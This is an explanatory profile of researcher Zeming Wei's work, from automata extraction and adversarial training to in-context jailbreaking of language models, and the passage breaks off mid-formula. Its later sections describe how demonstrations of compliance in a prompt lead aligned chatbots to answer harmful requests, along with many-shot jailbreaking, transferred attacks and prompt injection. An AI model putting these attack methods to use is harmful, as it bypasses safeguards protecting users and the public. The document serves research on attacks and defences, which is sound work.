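# Zeming Wei: Peking University researcher on the robustness and safety of AI models

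## Education, posts and collaborators, 2020 to 2026

Zeming Wei (魏泽明) is a researcher at Peking University in Beijing who works on the robustness and safety of AI models, studying how deliberate attacks make them fail and what can prevent it. Wei trained in mathematics and started with small neural networks, first translating their behaviour into simple machines that a person can inspect, then making image classifiers harder to fool. Since late 2023, Wei has mainly studied large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

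Wei's best-known paper, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), dates from Wei's undergraduate years. It showed that a few example conversations at the start of a prompt can make a chatbot much more or much less willing to answer harmful requests. Wei's personal homepage, whose latest entry is from June 2025, lists more than 200 citations for the paper.

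### The ideas behind the work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict how a passage of text continues. Training adjusts its parameters, usually billions of numerical settings, until it predicts well, and a network that predicts well enough can also answer questions and follow instructions. This training does not separate harmful text from harmless text, so the resulting model may continue a request for bomb-making instructions about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add safety alignment, which is further training intended to make the model helpful but have it refuse harmful requests.

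A jailbreak is an input that leads an aligned model to answer a request it should refuse. Some people write jailbreaks by hand, for instance by placing the request in a fictional scene or telling the model to begin its reply with "sure, here's". Others use a search program that repeatedly alters the prompt and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. Wei and colleagues saw drawbacks in both methods, because hand-written templates are rigid and the search can take hundreds of passes through the model.

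Researchers score attacks and defences by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model ends up answering. A higher ASR means a stronger attack or a weaker defence. AdvBench, the main test set in Wei's 2023 paper, has about 500 harmful requests, so a model that answers 50 of them under some attack has an ASR of about 10%. The same model can get a very different ASR if the requests, the attack, or the rule for deciding what counts as an answer changes, so comparing ASRs across papers is risky.

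In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or way of responding from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, if a user writes out three film reviews, each correctly labelled as favourable or unfavourable, and then a fourth with no label, the model will usually supply the missing one. The prompt can be written as a list $[x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x]$, where each $x_i$ is a request, each $y_i$ is the response to it, and the final $x$ is the request that still needs a response. Each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is a demonstration. Because the parameters don't change, the examples have no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include them.

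The last of these ideas, the adversarial example, is older than chatbots. An adversarial example is any input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can start with a photograph of a cat that an image classifier recognises correctly, work out which tiny change to each pixel would push the classifier furthest towards a mistake, and make all those changes at once. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it a dog. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer makes fresh adversarial examples at each step of training and trains the model to get them right.

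Jailbreaks found by a search program work much like these doctored photographs, but they change words instead of pixels. Adversarial training, the remedy for such images, has been harder to apply to language models. In 2023 and 2024, Wei and colleagues judged it somewhat impractical and ineffective for these models because of the huge number of parameters and the amount of data. This helps to explain why Wei, who already knew adversarial training well from image classifiers, looked for a defence that needed no training.

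### Peking University and Berkeley

Wei finished at Beijing No. 4 High School in June 2020 and entered Peking University's College of Engineering that September. According to the dates on Wei's homepage, Wei moved to the School of Mathematical Sciences in June 2021 and spent the remaining four years of the degree there. Wei won a first prize in the Beijing division of the national undergraduate mathematics contest in 2022 and a second prize in the national final in 2023.

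Wei's first paper, on turning neural networks that process language into small state machines, appeared at a formal-methods conference in 2022. In February 2023, a leading computer-vision conference accepted his paper on image classifiers.

Wei was a visiting student at the University of California, Berkeley, from August to December 2023, and in October became a fellow of the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). At Berkeley, Wei also worked with the computer-security researcher David Wagner's group on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model processes. The group's defence, Jatmo, fine-tunes a model for a single task, such as summarising reviews, so that it tends to ignore any other instructions in the text.

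Wei's homepage gives June 2025 as the expected date of the bachelor's degree. Wei almost certainly received it on time, since the page also lists two 2025 awards for excellent graduates, one from the university and one from the Beijing education authority.

### The current role

Wei's path after that is less well documented. Wei's homepage still has the word "undergraduate" in its first line, but it lists two elite doctoral programmes at Peking University among Wei's talent programmes, one in mathematics and one in applied mathematics at the Center for Machine Learning Research, so by mid-2025 Wei was set to stay on for a doctorate. A machine-generated online profile lists Wei as a PhD student under the Peking University professor Meng Sun from 2025, with internships at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, from May 2025 and at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large Chinese research institute, from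 October 2025.

Profiles of that sort contain mistakes, so each part needs its own support. In March 2025, Wei announced being selected for the internship track of ByteDance's Somersault Cloud Talent Program. This confirms a place on the programme, but not that the internship began in May. The evidence for Shanghai is better. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a February paper about models that write out their reasoning before they answer, lists Wei's affiliations as Shanghai AI Laboratory first and Peking University second. It lists only the Shanghai laboratory for the other three authors, as one would expect if Wei were a doctoral student interning there with its staff.

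Wei was at both institutions in February 2026 and was very probably a doctoral student at the university. The claim that Sun was Wei's supervisor relies on the machine-made profile, and their series of joint papers makes it plausible.

### Collaborators

Wei has worked with two Peking University professors in largely unrelated fields, Meng Sun and Yisen Wang. Of the ten papers and preprints that Wei selected for the homepage, Sun co-wrote four and Wang co-wrote four others.

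Sun works in formal methods, which use mathematical logic to establish what a program can and cannot do. According to a speaker biography for FACS 2024, a conference on the formal study of software components, Sun received a doctorate in applied mathematics from Peking University in 2005, spent four years at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, and became a full professor in Peking's School of Mathematical Sciences in 2017. Peking University's list of Sun's interests includes model checking and ends with deep learning. A model checker takes a simplified model of a system, made of states and moves between them, and searches it for any path to a bad state. Neural networks don't come with a simple set of states, so researchers try to extract one. Sun and Wei began with that problem in 2022. They returned to it in 2025 with the student Chengcan Wu,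 in a preprint that applies the same kind of abstraction to the safety of language models.

Yisen Wang connects Wei to robust machine learning, as the last author on Wei's main papers about adversarial training and the corresponding author of the 2023 paper on demonstrations. Peking University's *Yisen Wang* page lists machine learning theory and algorithms as research areas, with an emphasis on self-supervised learning (learning from data without labels), trustworthy machine learning and graph learning. Wei also seems to have been part of the group's daily life. Yichuan Mo, one of Yisen Wang's doctoral students and another author of the 2023 paper, lists Wei among "My Best Labmates" on the personal page *Welcome to Yichuan Mo’s Homepage!*. The list includes people who have since moved elsewhere, so it doesn't show where Wei works now.

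Yifei Wang, who supplied much of the theory, was one of those who moved. Yifei Wang and Wei were both in the School of Mathematical Sciences at the time of *CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an attempt to make adversarial training protect different kinds of image more evenly. By the May 2024 revision of the paper on demonstrations, Yifei Wang was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The two kept working together, and Stefanie Jegelka, also of MIT, joined them for a 2024 paper on why a language model can improve an answer by criticising it. Wei's 2026 work on reasoning models builds directly on that theory.

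Yihao Zhang, a fellow student, is a co-author on four of Wei's ten selected works. These cover nearly the whole range of Wei's topics: extracting state machines, adversarial training, a jailbreak attack, and the risk that later training undoes a model's safety alignment. (The Zhang on the 2026 paper is Qiaosheng Zhang of Shanghai AI Laboratory.) Two of the four papers include neither Sun nor Yisen Wang, and Wei is their corresponding author, the person responsible for a paper after publication. Senior researchers usually take that role, but Wei held it on three accepted papers before graduating, including these two.

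### Publications, grant and honours

Computer scientists treat their leading conferences much as other fields treat journals, and most of Wei's reviewed work has appeared at conferences. The image-classifier paper was at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, in 2023. ICML and NeurIPS, the two largest general machine learning conferences, have accepted several more, including three at NeurIPS in 2024 and a first-author paper at ICML in 2025. ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, accepted two for 2025 and chose one for a talk. The research on state machines appeared in a specialist journal, the *Journal of Logical and Algebraic Methods in Programming*.

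The 2023 paper on demonstrations was already Wei's most visible work by June 2025, when it was still a preprint. Mo now lists it as a 2026 article in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI), one of the most selective journals in the field. If so, it took about three years to appear in a journal, and for most of that time other researchers were citing a version that no journal had reviewed.

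In October 2024, the Beijing Natural Science Foundation approved a two-year grant (QY24035) for "Adversarial Safety Testing and Defense of AI Foundation Models", with Wei as principal investigator. The grant ran to September 2026, covering the end of Wei's bachelor's degree and the first year of the doctorate.

Wei's homepage has a long list of honours, many of them routine for a strong student. Two from 2024 are more notable. Wei received the May 4th Scholarship, which Wei describes as Peking University's highest honour scholarship, and was the only undergraduate in the School of Mathematical Sciences to get it that year. Wei also won a best-paper prize at the first ICML workshop on in-context learning, awarded by specialists in the subject for which Wei had become known a few months earlier.

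Other researchers share Wei's name, so publication databases may include their work under the same entry. The bibliography site CSAuthors, on its page *Zeming Wei*, credits a single author with at least 31 papers between 2020 and 2025. One is a 2020 journal article about aligning images from different parts of the spectrum, but this Wei was at high school until June of that year. Two more look just as out of place, a 2023 paper on storing soil data on a blockchain and a 2025 preprint on how robots might recognise what they can do with three-dimensional objects. Neither topic is related to anything on Wei's homepage, and without proof of authorship all three papers are best left out. The site also counts at least three papers twice, once as a preprint and once in a conference's proceedings. That leaves about 25 works up to the summer of 2025, including Jatmo, which appeared at the security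 conference ESORICS in 2024.

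## Interpreting and hardening small neural networks, 2022 to 2025

Wei's earliest research tried to replace recurrent neural networks (RNNs) with much simpler machines that give the same answers. RNNs were a standard tool for language before transformers, the design behind today's LLMs, replaced them. An RNN reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. The summary is a long list of numbers, so nobody can tell by looking at it why an RNN has labelled a comment as toxic.

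The simpler machine is a weighted finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and numerical weights on the moves between them. Each word has a table, called a transition matrix, that gives the probability of moving from any state to any other when the machine reads that word. A person can check these probabilities against common sense. In 2021, Zhang, Du and colleagues turned a network that sorts news by topic into an automaton with 42 states (*Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*). One state corresponded to a 94% probability of the label "health". When the machine read the word "health", it moved into that state with a probability of 0.42 from one other state and 0.83 from another, and it stayed there if it was already in that state.

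### Building the automaton

In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022), Wei, Sun and Xiyue Zhang, who led the 2021 work, kept this general plan but changed how the tables are filled in. They run the RNN on its training sentences and record the probability it gives each label after every word. A clustering program then groups similar outputs. Each group becomes a state, and the average of its outputs, called its centre, gives the label probabilities for that state. Because the method groups outputs and ignores the running summary, it also works on a network whose insides are hidden.

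The next step is counting. For each word $\sigma$, the matrix $\hat T_\sigma[i,j]$ holds the number of times the RNN went from state $i$ to state $j$ on reading that word. Dividing every row by its total turns the counts into probabilities, and the result is the transition matrix $E_\sigma$. To label a new sentence $w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n$, the machine multiplies the matrices in order,

$$\text{label probabilities} \;=\; I\,\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} E_{w_t}\Big)\,F,$$

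where $I$ marks the starting state and $F$ lists the centres.

Most words are too rare for this to work well. One of the two test sets, a collection of news titles called QC, has 20,317 different words but only 205,927 words in total. Using Zipf's law, the rule that a few words make up most of any text, Wei and colleagues estimated that half of the vocabulary occurs about twice or less. Their automaton for QC has 40 states, so a word seen twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its matrix, and the other rows are empty.

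There were two easy ways to fill an empty row. Zeros make the machine lose track of the sentence, because any weight on that state disappears. Equal probabilities for all states keep the weight but throw away everything known about the word. The 2022 method borrows from the states where the word did occur, and gives more say to those with similar centres:

$$E_\sigma[i,j] = \beta\,\frac{\sum_k e^{-M[i,k]}\,\hat T_\sigma[k,j]}{\sum_l \sum_k e^{-M[i,k]}\,\hat T_\sigma[k,l]} + (1-\beta)\,\delta_{ij}.$$

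Here $M[i,k]$ is the distance between the centres of states $i$ and $k$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. $\beta$ is the weight given to the borrowed moves. The rest of the probability goes to staying in the same state, since many words don't change the RNN's output much.

The second problem is lost context. An RNN's summary can hold details from far back in a sentence, but the automaton records only which of 40 states it is in. Wei and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with $\hat E_\sigma = \alpha I_n + (1-\alpha)E_\sigma$, where $I_n$ is the matrix that leaves every state unchanged. This makes the automaton more likely to stay in its current state, which gives it a crude, short memory of earlier words. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the move prompted by the latest word counts for 60% of the automaton's position, the one before it for 24%, and the one before that for about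 10%.

### A toy example

Suppose an automaton for spotting toxic comments has two states. State 1 is "probably fine", with a 10% probability of toxic, and state 2 is "probably toxic", with 80%. The word "drivel" occurred four times in the training comments, always when the network was in state 1. It stayed there once and moved to state 2 three times. Nobody has seen what the word does in state 2, so the second row is empty. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, which are the values used in the paper for its toxic-comment data, the steps give

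$$\hat T=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;E=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.75\\0.075&0.925\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\hat E=\begin{pmatrix}0.40&0.60\\0.06&0.94\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row of $E$ is 0.3 times the borrowed row (0.25, 0.75) plus 0.7 times the row for staying put, (0, 1). Distance makes no difference here because there is only one state to borrow from, but it would with more states.

If the machine is equally likely to be in either state when it reads "drivel", it has a 0.77 probability of being in state 2 afterwards, and the probability of toxic rises from 45% to about 64%. Filling the row with zeros would have lost half of the total weight. Filling it with equal probabilities would also have been odd, because a rude word would then give a comment that already looked toxic an even chance of going back to "probably fine".

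The formula doesn't work for a word that never occurred in training, because every count is zero. To handle such words, Wei and colleagues made extra sentences by replacing some real words with a placeholder for "unknown word", and recorded how the RNN responded to the placeholder. They also replaced some words with synonyms to collect more moves for rare words.

### How well the automaton matches the network

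The measure of success is the consistency rate, the share of test sentences that the automaton and the RNN label the same way, correctly or not. The QC network sorts titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy. The second network separates toxic from harmless comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages with 90% accuracy.

| How the empty rows are filled | QC news titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
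| Zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Borrowed moves | 80% | 91% |
| Borrowed moves, with context adjustment | 82% | 92% |
| Borrowed moves, with context adjustment and extra sentences | 84% | 94% |

Borrowing accounts for most of the improvement, but the table slightly overstates its contribution. With the context adjustment and the extra sentences, filling by equal probabilities reaches 76% on QC and 91% on the toxic comments, so borrowing then adds only eight and three points. The 2021 method filled missing rows by looking up a similar word that did occur in that state. Wei and colleagues objected that the lookup is slow, but they didn't run it, so their results can't show which method is more faithful to the network.

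### Using the automaton to explain decisions

The journal version, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses the matrices and adds a stricter test, which compares the two sets of probabilities as well as the final labels. The context adjustment worsens results on this test. On QC, it increased the distance between the automaton and the RNN from 0.10 to 0.13. The adjusted automaton picks the same label as the RNN more often, but its probabilities are further from the RNN's.

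The main addition is an influence score for each word. It is the average change in the label probabilities when the machine reads the word, with each state weighted by how often the RNN visits it. If the toy network above spends 80% of its time in state 1, "drivel" scores about +0.33 for toxic. For the QC network, the top words for sport include "players", "lockout" and "knicks", and those for business include "stocks" and "mortgage". An explanation should also reveal quirks like the one in the health list, where "crackers" comes between "disease" and "cancer", perhaps because the training data had a run of stories about one food product.

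Wei and colleagues then looked for pairs of words with similar meanings but very different matrices, such as "exercise" and "sports". The RNN gave the title "exercise helps her age swimmingly" a 98.9% probability of being about health. When "sports" replaced "exercise", it gave a 92.7% probability to sport. Replacing the single most influential word in a QC title with its partner from such a pair made the network misclassify it 34% of the time, compared with 17% for ordinary synonyms. A looser rule for what counts as similar raised that to 44%, but it also introduced some bad grammar and shifts in meaning.

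They also found that a new RNN learns faster when it starts with these matrices as its description of each word. This has limited use, because the matrices have to come from an RNN already trained on the task. The idea of grouping a network's behaviour into states also applies beyond RNNs, and the 2025 preprint with Chengcan Wu relies on it.

### The adversarial training objective

The swap from "exercise" to "sports" is an adversarial example made of words. Wei's other early strand, mostly with Yisen Wang's group, was adversarial training for image classifiers. Put as a formula, its aim is

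$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{A_1+A_2+\cdots+A_N}{N},\qquad\text{where}\quad A_i=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The $N$ training images are $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and their correct labels are $y_1,\dots,y_N$. The classifier $f$ has parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ increases as the classifier's answer gets worse. In the inner part, $A_i$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to image $i$ that makes the loss as large as possible. The margin $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Under the most common measure of size, $\ell_\infty$, a margin of 8/255 means that each colour value can change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. In the outer part, the developer adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss small despite the attacker's changes.

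Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so a program approximates the solution by changing the image in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulling the image back inside the margin after each step. With ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computation. Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, and by accuracy on unaltered images, which adversarial training nearly always lowers.

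### Why some classes stay fragile

*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) reported average robust accuracy of 51% on CIFAR-10, the field's standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, but only 23% for the worst class. Xu, Liu and colleagues had found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) that adversarial training widens such gaps. It reduced accuracy on unaltered images more for cats and dogs than for cars and ships, and it also protected the cats and dogs less against attacks.

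In *CFA*, their paper for CVPR 2023, Wei and colleagues traced part of the problem to using the same settings for every class. A cat already looks a good deal like a dog, so a margin that is reasonable for ships may ask the classifier to get right cats that it has no real hope of telling apart from dogs. Their method therefore gives each class $k$ its own margin,

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\epsilon,$$

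where $t_k$ is the class's robust accuracy on the training images so far and $\lambda$ is a fixed base. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a class at 80% trains with 1.3 times the usual margin and a class at 30% with 0.8 times. A similar rule sets the weight of the robustness penalty in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that scores accuracy and stability separately. The last part of the method averages the network's parameters over the course of training, which smooths out swings between classes, and leaves out any moment at which the worst class was doing too badly.

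An outside group, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), has since tested the method in *DAFA*. When they added it to TRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy for the worst class rose from 21.3% to 27.6%. The average also rose, from 49.8% to 50.8%, which none of the four rival methods in the same test achieved. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about two points. The CIFAR-10 result holds up, but it didn't carry over to harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the worst class only rose from 1.3% to 1.7%, and the average fell by two points. On STL-10, another ten-class set, the worst class didn't improve.

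Lee and colleagues' own method reached 30.5% for the worst class on CIFAR-10, and it gives hard classes *larger* margins, the opposite of Wei's rule. They reason that attacks mostly make a model mistake a cat for a dog or another similar animal, and seldom for a ship, so training should push the boundary between cats and similar animals away from the cats. Most of the gain, however, came from another part of the method, which makes mistakes on hard classes count for more in the loss. That change alone gave 28.1%, while the larger margins alone gave 23.6%. Wei's rule was also combined with another technique, parameter averaging, so neither result settles whether hard classes should have larger or smaller margins.

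Researchers have since moved on from both. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two more passes over the training data can make an already robust classifier's robustness more even across classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) calculates each class's weight by solving for the worst possible mix of classes, instead of using a hand-made rule like the one above.

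### Changing the weights instead of the image

Wei's next paper on the subject asked whether a classifier could gain some robustness without the loss of accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that other researchers invented to make classifiers more accurate on new images. At each step it looks for the small change to the network's parameters that does the most harm, and trains the network to do well in spite of it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, set the two methods side by side:

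$$\min_w \mathbb{E}\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v;\,x,y)\ \ \text{(SAM)},\qquad \min_w \mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w;\,x+\delta,y)\ \ \text{(adversarial training)}.$$

The only difference is whether the attacker may change the input or the weights. In a single layer that computes $Wx$, a change $\delta$ to the input adds $W\delta$ to the result, and a change $V$ to the weights adds $Vx$. Later layers receive a slightly wrong signal in both cases, so training a network to tolerate one kind of change may help it tolerate the other.

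To make this precise, Zhang and colleagues analysed a toy problem with two labels. One feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and a small attack can't flip it. Another $n$ features each lean towards the label by a tiny amount $\eta$, so they are useful together but easy to corrupt. The more a classifier relies on the first feature relative to the rest, the more robust it is. Ordinary training gives that ratio the value

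$$W_R^* = \frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training increases the ratio by replacing $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$ in the denominator. SAM also increases it, but only by a factor of about $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, adversarial training doubles the ratio, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The theory therefore predicts the direction of SAM's effect correctly, but SAM needs much larger changes to the weights for the effect to be visible.

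In experiments the effect was easy to see. These are the results on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (ordinary training) | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD (ordinary training) | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, usual margin | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial training, one-eighth of that margin | 74.3% | 57.9% |

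Zhang and colleagues emphasized the rise in robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4%. Compared with SGD, the better of the two ordinary methods, SAM roughly doubles robust accuracy, which is still a good result for a method that also improves ordinary accuracy. SAM also did better on CIFAR-10, with 51.8% against 31.7% for SGD. It also helped a small language model that rates film reviews, where one word-swapping attack succeeded 17.1% of the time after SAM and 22.7% after ordinary training.

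The image attacks were a quarter or less of the size that adversarial training normally prepares for, too small to show whether SAM offers any protection at the usual strength. The last row of the table also weakens the proposal to use SAM as a lightweight substitute. Adversarial training with a small margin was about four points lower than SAM in ordinary accuracy but more than twice as robust. SAM makes sense for a developer who can't give up those four points or can't pay for the extra computing that adversarial training needs.

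### Features that several classes share

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images rises to a peak and then falls, even though it keeps rising on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The third paper, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), proposed an explanation, which first circulated as a preprint in 2023.

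Their idea starts from features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels are good evidence that a picture doesn't show a cat. But they also raise the classifier's score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, and the usual training labels count any score for "truck" as an error. Early in training, the loss is large and wheels help to reduce it. Later, the remaining loss comes largely from such scores, so the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on something only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. The classifier then loses evidence that it needs on new images.

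To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature contributes to the score for the correct class, averaged the contributions over all attacked test images in that class, and compared the resulting lists for every pair of classes. The comparison gives 1 for two classes that rely on the same features in the same proportions and 0 for two that share no features. The sum of the positive values is the class attribution similarity (CAS), which is at most 90 for ten classes.

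They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data. It was most robust after the 108th pass, with a robust accuracy of 47.8% and a CAS of 25.6. By the end, robust accuracy had dropped to 42.5% and CAS to 9.0. The same fall in sharing appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in a small vision transformer. In a kind of adversarial training that uses less compute but sometimes collapses, CAS fell to 2.1 as robust accuracy dropped to almost zero.

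The explanation also fits an older finding that adversarial training works better with soft labels, such as 90% car and 8% truck for a single picture. Soft labels don't penalize the network for using features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels, and CAS hardly fell between the best point in training and the end when they were used. In a simplified problem with three classes, Wei and colleagues proved that shared features always help under attack, that training drops them once the margin passes a threshold, and that soft labels raise this threshold.

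This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that similar classes hurt each other's performance, because wheels distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight classes but don't help tell a car from a truck.

The experiments don't directly test whether sharing features makes a network robust. Sharing and robustness fall together late in training, but Wei and colleagues didn't force a network to keep its shared features, with everything else unchanged, to see whether it stayed robust. The soft-label experiments come closest, but soft labels change other things too. The paper's figures also show that sharing alone doesn't explain robustness. After ten passes the network had a CAS of 16.7 and a robust accuracy of 36.9%, yet by the end of training it shared far less and was more robust. The results also depend on how images are compared. When Wei and colleagues compared all pairs of individual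 images instead of class averages, the values stayed near zero throughout training. They found a signal again when they matched each image with its most similar counterpart in the other class, but this method favours finding some similarity.

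## Steering a model's safety with examples in the prompt, 2023 to 2026

Wei's October 2023 paper on demonstrations changed only the text placed before a user's request, whereas adversarial training makes a model more robust by changing its parameters.

Wei and colleagues' in-context attack uses demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which make the model more likely to comply with the next one. Their in-context defence uses demonstrations of refusals, which make the model more likely to refuse. Both rely on in-context learning, so a developer can't remove the weakness without also losing a useful skill.

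To use the defence, a developer puts one or more example refusals in front of the user's message. A typical demonstration is a request for help breaking into someone's account, followed by a polite refusal. The defence requires no access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents a model from someone else can also use it. When the model runs, the defence adds only the time needed to process the extra text.

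### Why a few examples might be enough

Wei and colleagues treat an aligned model as a mixture of two simpler models. One, $P_H$, writes harmful responses and the other, $P_S$, writes safe ones:

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda)P_S.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the share of harmful behaviour left after safety alignment, so it should be small. The theory also requires a gap, $\Delta$, between the two parts. A harmful response must be at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_H$ as under $P_S$, and a safe response must be at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_S$ as under $P_H$.

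Each demonstration then works like a piece of evidence about which part is writing. By Bayes' rule, every harmful demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of $P_H$ by at least $e^{\Delta}$. After $k$ of them,

$$\frac{\text{weight on } P_H}{\text{weight on } P_S} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{k\Delta}.$$

The theorem turns this into a number of examples. To bring the model's rate of harmful answers within $\varepsilon$ of the rate for $P_H$ alone, it is enough to have

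$$k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

harmful demonstrations. For safe demonstrations and $P_S$, the same formula holds with $1-\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 2$. For harmful demonstrations, the sum in brackets is $0.69+4.61+3.00 = 8.29$, and half of that is 4.15, so five are enough. For safe demonstrations, the middle term is close to zero and the sum is 3.70, so two are enough. The defender needs fewer because the model already leans towards safety.

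Because $\lambda$ appears inside a logarithm, further safety training does little to stop the attack. Making the model ten times safer, with $\lambda = 0.001$, raises the number of harmful demonstrations the attack needs from five to six.

### Problems with the theory

The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but fewer may be enough. With the same values, suppose each harmful demonstration multiplies the odds of $P_H$ by exactly $e^2$. The weight on $P_H$ then rises from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and 97% over the first four demonstrations, so four are enough to bring it within the 5% tolerance.

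The slack matters more for the defence. A bare harmful request with no demonstrations already meets the safe target, because the weight on $P_H$ starts at only 1%, so the two safe demonstrations in the example aren't needed. The defence is useful when someone adds a jailbreak prompt, but the theorem doesn't include one.

One could model a jailbreak as an increase in $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ rose to 0.9, the formula would give three safe demonstrations. But the theory doesn't specify how much a given jailbreak raises $\lambda$, or whether the jailbreak has other effects.

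The theory's most doubtful assumption is that demonstrations shift only the balance between $P_H$ and $P_S$ and leave both unchanged. In practice, a model also picks up the topic, format and tone of its examples, so a harmful demonstration about fraud may have more effect on a request about fraud than on one about weapons. The order of the demonstrations also makes no difference in the theory, because multiplying the odds by the same numbers in any order gives the same result.

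*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports experiments on four models in which examples of helpful answers to harmless requests made some models more willing to answer harmful ones and others less willing. Two fixed distributions are too simple to explain this result. If both distributions give the same answer to an ordinary question about geography, that answer is no evidence for either and should have no effect on safety.

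### Results on the models of the time

The attack succeeded 81% of the time on the 2023 version of GPT-4, the strongest model then available to the public. It did so even though OpenAI had trained the model at length to refuse harmful requests and the attacker could change only the prompt.

In its best-known result, the defence cut the attack success rate on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, from 21% to 0%. The test used a transferred attack, in which a search program finds a string of text that jailbreaks one model and the attacker reuses it on another.

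*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same people, included the defence in its comparisons on AdvBench. The defence again reduced a transferred attack's success rate on Llama-2 to 0%, this time from 41%. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot that is easier to jailbreak, it cut the transferred attack's success rate from 90% to 17%, and cut the rate for a version of the attack that searches afresh for each request from 95% to 4%. It barely affected AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable instructions instead of odd strings, which still succeeded 86% of the time, down from 91%.

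Putting examples of refusals in every prompt might also make a model worse at ordinary work. Wei and colleagues tested for this, and an outside group tested for it again in 2026 on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, conversation and long documents. On four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defence never lowered a score by more than 1.5 points. However, the same group found the defence weak against long attacks.

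### Much longer prompts

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which cites Wei's paper. By then some models could read very long prompts, so an attacker could include far more than a few demonstrations. The researchers found that the attack became more effective as they added demonstrations.

The direction fits the theorem, in which each harmful demonstration adds to the effect of the ones before it. The amount is harder to reconcile with it, because if five examples were usually enough, a much longer prompt would add little. Either the gap $\Delta$ is far smaller than 2 for a well-trained model, or later examples have less effect than earlier ones, which contradicts the theory.

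### Learning from the model's own criticism

The 2023 defence needs someone to choose good refusals, a step that self-correction avoids. The model answers a request, criticises its answer, and then writes a new one with the first answer and the criticism in its prompt. Wang and colleagues, including Wei, asked how a network could improve this way without changing its parameters.

They added a rating $r_i$ to each demonstration, so the prompt becomes a list of triples $(x, y_i, r_i)$. Bad answers are useful too, because the rating marks them as bad. Developers use the same sort of rated answers in safety training, so they call the process in-context alignment.

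The proof is about a much simpler task than conversation. The right answer is a linear function of the request, and the network sees only some earlier guesses and their ratings. Suppose that it has two guesses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and that $y_1$ has the better rating. One step of ordinary training on this comparison would change the current answer $\hat y$ to

$$\hat y + 2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1-y_2),$$

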